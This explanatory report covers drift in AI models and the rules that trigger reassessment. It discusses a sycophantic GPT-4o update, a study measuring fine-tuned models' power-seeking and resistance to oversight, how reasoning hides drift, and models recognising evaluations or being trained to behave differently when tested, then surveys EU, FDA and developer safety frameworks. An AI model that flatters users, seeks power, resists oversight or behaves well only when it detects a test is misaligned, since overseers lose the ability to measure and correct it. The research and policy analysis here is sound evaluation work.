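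One of the changes rewarded the model during training for answers similar to ones users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the changes had weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had assessed the changes both separately and together, as the FDA asks device makers to do. The combined update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results. It had no release test for sycophancy, the behaviour that changed.

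*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, September 2025) describes three faults involving the company's servers that overlapped in August and early September. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers then made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests.

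Meanwhile, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third fault came from an update to the code that picks each token. The update exposed a hidden error in other software that sometimes excluded the most probable token.

Users' complaints were hard to interpret because the faults had different symptoms and affected different hardware at different rates. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

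Hourly checks like those Chauvin and colleagues ran on 189 endpoints, none of them Anthropic's, would probably not have caught the first fault early. With 0.8 per cent of requests misdirected, a monitor sending one request an hour would have had a request misdirected on only about one day in six, and one odd reply among 24 barely changes an average. Both companies were also explaining their own mistakes, and outsiders can't check those explanations without the companies' records.

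### An instrument for fine-tuned models

A business that fine-tunes a model may not know all the ways the model has changed. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began to claim that AI should enslave humanity. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches computer science at Stanford, built a test for such side effects and described it in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026). He tried it on two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't.

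The test covers three tendencies. Thirty questions ask whether the model would turn down resources or powers that its task doesn't need, and another 30 ask whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Kaplan had each of these questions written in six wordings. The last 35 items are harmful requests from an existing benchmark. A separate AI model sorts the replies into categories, and only a clear refusal of extra power or a clear acceptance of oversight counts as aligned. The statistical analysis treats the six wordings of a question as one piece of evidence because they tend to get similar answers.

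In Kaplan's null test, every version of a model answers every question twice. On the questions about power, which he calls self-interest, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for 2 of the 40 versions and settings he tested, as expected by chance at the 5 per cent level. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability, and the AI scorer contributed 2 to 16 per cent. A larger set of questions would therefore improve the test more than a better scorer would.

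To produce drift of a known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and answers and varied the share of subtly harmful answers, which he calls the dose. Because any fine-tuning can alter behaviour, he used a model fine-tuned only on correct answers as the reference. Even fine-tuning on correct answers reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama refused by 19 percentage points.

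He also calculated the smallest true shift that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time. This is 2.8 standard errors, since a measured shift has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. On self-interest, the smallest detectable shift was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. On harmful requests it was between 11 and 23 points, so that part of the test can detect only large changes. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

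Many published results come from samples too small to detect small differences in behaviour, and one influential evaluation used eight questions. Kaplan calculates that a study would need about 4,000 independent replies from each model to tell a misbehaviour rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent.

A single overall score can miss large changes in individual tendencies. A preliminary run measured seven tendencies in Qwen before and after training on purely harmful advice. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but answers about self-interest became about 18 points less aligned and answers about oversight about 16, although the second figure was borderline. If two of seven scores fall by 17 points and the others don't change, the average falls by only about 5, which this run was too small to detect. Kaplan chose these two tendencies for the main study because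 they had changed most, so he wrote new questions in case the first result was due to chance. On the new questions, the self-interest score fell by 12 points.

### How reasoning hid the drift

The table shows the main study's change in the share of aligned answers about self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
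|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen looked unaffected until 90 per cent of the training answers were harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights had already drifted by 30 points at 75 per cent. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money, so a model could pass a safety test in one setting and misbehave in another with no change to its weights.

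A separate measurement supports the results obtained with reasoning off. Kaplan used other researchers' code to measure a pattern of activity inside the model associated with seeking power. At a dose of 75 per cent, this measurement had moved 71 per cent of the way to its value in the fully harmful version. But training on correct advice moved it about twice as far as the harmful content added afterwards did, so it means little without a comparison model.

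Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. In another run at the 75 per cent dose, Qwen's drift was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points when it could reason for 256 tokens, which was usually too few for it to finish reasoning. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with rows of dots or a meaningless repeated sentence, this seemed to hide about a third of the drift, although the result was uncertain.

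One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how Qwen answers without reasoning first. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the original safety training. Kaplan found little sign that the model was planning something harmful and then hiding it, as harmful reasoning came before an aligned answer in under 2 per cent of replies. Nobody has yet tested whether the drift still disappears when the fine-tuning examples include reasoning.

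Kaplan tested two models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and caused the drift on purpose. He didn't test any developer's update or any change that built up over months. Most doses had only one training run. Moving an unchanged model to a different server shifted its score by up to 3 points, about the size of the smallest drift the test can detect. The experiments are good evidence that reasoning can hide a change, but they didn't measure how often this happens in the products people use.

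### When a model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model answers test questions the way it answers real ones, but Kaplan's questions were easy to recognize as a test. Two AI judges rated them 6 out of 7, on average, for how much they looked like one.

He found no sign that this affected his results. Answers to the most test-like questions about self-interest drifted about as much as answers to the least test-like ones. The original Qwen model mentioned being tested most often when the prompt included 100 examples of harmful medical advice. It did so in 75 per cent of its reasoning, and its answers didn't become less aligned. Kaplan finds this reassuring, but a model that behaved well because it had noticed a test would have produced the same result.

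Other research that Kaplan cites is mixed. One study found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. In another, researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. In a third, extra safety training made a misaligned model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent carrying out tasks with software tools. In 2026 Anthropic reported that an outside evaluator had declined to give an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

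A null test can't reveal this problem, because a model that recognizes the test both times will answer consistently. Kaplan suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use, or reading the model's internal activity, which outsiders usually can't do with commercial models. He hasn't tried either method on a model that hides its drift on purpose.

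## Which changes to an AI system trigger a new safety assessment

The rules that apply determine whether anyone has to reassess a model after a company switches off its reasoning. Some are laws, but the developers of the most capable models still write many of their own rules.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, needs a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended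 purpose.

The reference version is therefore the system as first assessed, plus any changes the provider planned at the time. Suppose the provider of the ranking software documented that it would retrain the software every three months and keep its accuracy above a stated level. Retraining within those limits isn't a substantial modification, but selling the software to help employers decide whom to dismiss would be, because that changes its purpose.

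The Act gives no number for how large a change must be, and it doesn't expressly tell providers to add up small changes. A provider that considered each update separately could conclude ten times that compliance was unaffected, even if the ten updates together broke a requirement. A careful provider would check the current system against the requirements, which stay fixed, and so would notice the problem at the tenth update. In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* reported that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the term "substantial modification".

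The provider makes the first judgement, and national authorities can challenge it. A distributor or user that substantially modifies a high-risk system may also take on the provider's duties, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU has moved the start date for systems used in areas such as employment, education and policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, until their design changes significantly. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, noted before the delay became law that the cut-off was still 2 August 2026, so a system launched between then and December 2027 would not be exempt. The exemption gives owners of older systems a reason to describe their changes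 as minor.

### One third of the original compute

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a numerical threshold for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. They treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a separate model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴.

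Companies can calculate how much computing power a change will take before they start, and a high threshold spares thousands of small firms the paperwork required of a model's developer. But computing power is a poor guide to how a change will affect behaviour. Kaplan made a small model much more willing to seek power by fine-tuning it on 6,000 questions and answers, which takes far less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train the original model.

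The threshold also applies to each modification separately. If five companies modify a model in turn, each using a fifth of the original computing power, none of them crosses the threshold, even though together they use as much as the original training did. The original developer's later updates don't count as modifications, because the Commission treats them as part of the same model's lifecycle. Other duties cover those updates if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

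### Changes the FDA approves in advance

Makers of AI medical devices can agree future changes with the FDA through a predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in December 2022. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new submission. The ordinary rules for altered devices apply to any change outside the plan.

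For example, the maker of a program that finds bleeding on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could let the maker release a retrained version only if it misses no more cases on a fixed test set than the version the FDA authorised.

In its guidance, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks the maker to compare the device with each planned change against the device without any changes, and then to assess the cumulative effect of all the changes. The maker does this before making any of them.

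The law also limits predicate creep. A later device can cite as its predicate only the version that the FDA authorised, not a version the maker altered under a plan. Without this limit, a device could drift as far as its plan allowed and then serve as the starting point for the next device.

However, a plan covers only what its writers foresaw. If hospitals start using the program on a different kind of patient, a retrained version could pass every test in the plan and still do worse in practice.

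### What the leading developers compare

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for deciding when a model's capabilities require stronger safeguards. The table is based on the versions from July 2026 (Anthropic), April 2025 (OpenAI) and September 2025 (Google DeepMind).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with** | All models whose risks it has publicly analysed | Its existing reports on capabilities and safeguards | The version it last assessed |
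| **Change that counts** | A "significantly more capable" model; otherwise a report every 3–6 months | A new frontier model, an update with an unexpectedly large gain, or a new use that outdates the reports | Meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance |
| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
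| **Small changes added up?** | Yes, in the regular reports | Only if somebody notices that the reports are out of date | Not explicitly |

All three developers once used numerical thresholds to decide when to test again. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. The current wording is more flexible, but outsiders can't check whether a gain was "material" or "unexpected". OpenAI's wording also leaves room for drift, because the company could have expected each gain in a series of small ones.

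These rules mainly require a new assessment when a model has become more capable. Switching off a model's reasoning usually makes it less capable, so this change probably wouldn't trigger an assessment, even if the model also became less safe. Anthropic's regular reports are the most likely to cover the change, since they discuss how models tend to behave as well as what they can do.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

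Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy had the clearest numerical trigger. From October 2024, it required Anthropic to carry out a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months of improvements made after the main training had accumulated. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, so doubling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency raises it fourfold.

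Suppose each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the last. The second has 2.25 times the starting level, the third about 3.4 times and the fourth about 5.1 times, so the fourth triggers an assessment. Comparing each model only with the one before it would have shown a factor of 1.5 every time. After the assessment, later models are compared with the fourth, just as later changes to a medical device are compared with the version the FDA last cleared.

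The fourfold trigger was based on a sixfold buffer in the 2023 version of the policy. A model that passed its tests should be at least a factor of six short of the dangerous capability. After a fourfold increase it would still be short by a factor of at least 1.5, so the next test would come in time. But in October 2024, according to its log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026), the company disclosed that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the buffer and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods. The new version kept the fourfold trigger but dropped the sixfold requirement, which had been much of the justification for it.

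The compute trigger applies to a much larger training run but not to changes that use little compute, such as the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The time trigger is meant for improvements that can't be expressed as compute, but its six-month interval is too long for a faulty update that reaches users immediately. Even if the GPT-4o update had triggered an assessment for catastrophic risks, the assessment might not have covered flattery.

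The time trigger was originally three months. In the same disclosure, Anthropic reported that its latest tests had come three days late and said the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality work. That reason is plausible, but the company did relax the deadline soon after missing it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has neither trigger. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models and on internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

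Regular reports catch an accumulation of small changes without anyone having to measure each one, but they can be slow. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so a change made the day after that date could go unreported for about seven months if it doesn't make a model significantly more capable.

Each report must explain noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report. If Anthropic loosened its safeguards slightly before each report, no single report would have to describe the total change. But each report must also estimate the risk that remains after all safeguards, and a careful estimate should reflect their combined loosening even if no report lists the individual changes.

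### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic has published at least nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The table tracks four clauses.

| Clause | 2023 | October 2024 to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When to assess again** | Fourfold compute or three months | Fourfold compute or six months | Every 3–6 months, or for a significantly more capable model |
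| **If safeguards aren't ready** | Pause | Use equally strong interim measures or restrict the model | Delay required only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| **If competitors are reckless** | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe | A footnote allows weaker safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without them | Competitors' conduct shapes the whole policy |
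| **Safeguards for future models** | Define the next level's tests in advance | Promise dropped | Arguments for safety replace fixed lists of controls |

The best-known change is in the second row. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original policy as committing the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required the stronger safeguards, or interim protection, for the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment.

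Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence of a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it can match them. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

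The company's reason is that total risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Critics reply that a promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping. Nathan Calvin listed the loss of Anthropic's unilateral commitment among the reasons to doubt its stated caution, in objections that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement whose signers included two Nobel laureates. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, the statement accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win trust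 while quietly retreating from earlier commitments.

Anthropic (2026) announced the February revision in a post the same day, gave it a new version number and explained its thinking, so "quietly" is a poor description of it. People could judge the decision as a whole when it happened.

Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. That difficulty is a fair reason for a rewrite, but the rewrite also removed a demanding rule shortly before it might have applied.

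Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable but that companies should slow down. On 30 November the company acted on this. It had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. So Anthropic can slow down without a pledge, but it then chooses how long to wait.

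### The smaller edits

The clause on reckless competitors looks more like gradual drift. In 2023 it was an exception for an extreme emergency. A year later it was a footnote about any rival that passed a threshold without safeguards, and then it became the reasoning behind the whole policy. The last step was large and public, but it would have looked smaller when compared only with the footnote than when compared with the 2023 version.

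A second example is a footnote from May 2025. The policy's security standard for more dangerous models had not required protection against the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 widened this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main threats didn't depend on theft. Eight days later, it applied the standard to a model for the first time.

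Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for automated AI research. Crossing it brings the promises about delay into force and can require an outside review. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, which is easier to double. In July it added that the threshold isn't crossed if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

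For example, suppose effective compute grew ninefold in each of two years, but would have grown only threefold in the second year without AI's help. AI doubled the rate that year, since ninefold growth is two threefold increases, but the threshold isn't crossed under the July wording. Anthropic says that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend might simply continue.

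Both edits ruled out readings under which the company would have crossed the threshold sooner, but it could still cross it. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the definition. A few days later the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on 19 November that the company had activated part of the policy.

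Other edits made the policy stricter. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The July version requires the company to disclose every redaction, though it also lets Anthropic show the full reports to 200 employees instead of all regular staff. With so few edits, some of them stricter and some looser, the record doesn't establish that the policy steadily weakened through small steps, and the clearest loosening came in the big rewrite.

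### Who keeps track of the edits

Anthropic makes it fairly easy to compare versions of its policy. It keeps old versions online and publishes marked-up copies of four later ones, each showing changes from the previous version. Version 3.0 has no marked-up copy, and one would probably be unreadable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the policy since the previous report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed, so readers can check whether a goal became easier.

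Anthropic's summaries of its policy changes are less complete than the changelog inside the policy. The changelog records that version 2.1 dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. The summary on the company's website describes that version as minor updates and mentions only what it added or clarified.

Some outsiders track these documents too. The Midas Project, a non-profit, keeps a public log of changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. SaferAI, which rates the frameworks, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the October 2024 revision. Neither the log of individual edits nor the overall rating measures whether small edits tend to go in one direction.

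California has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The developer makes the first judgement about what is material. Anthropic meets such legal requirements through a separate compliance framework, a case of layering. The duty to justify changes therefore probably applies to the compliance framework and not to the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Calvin, the compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company.
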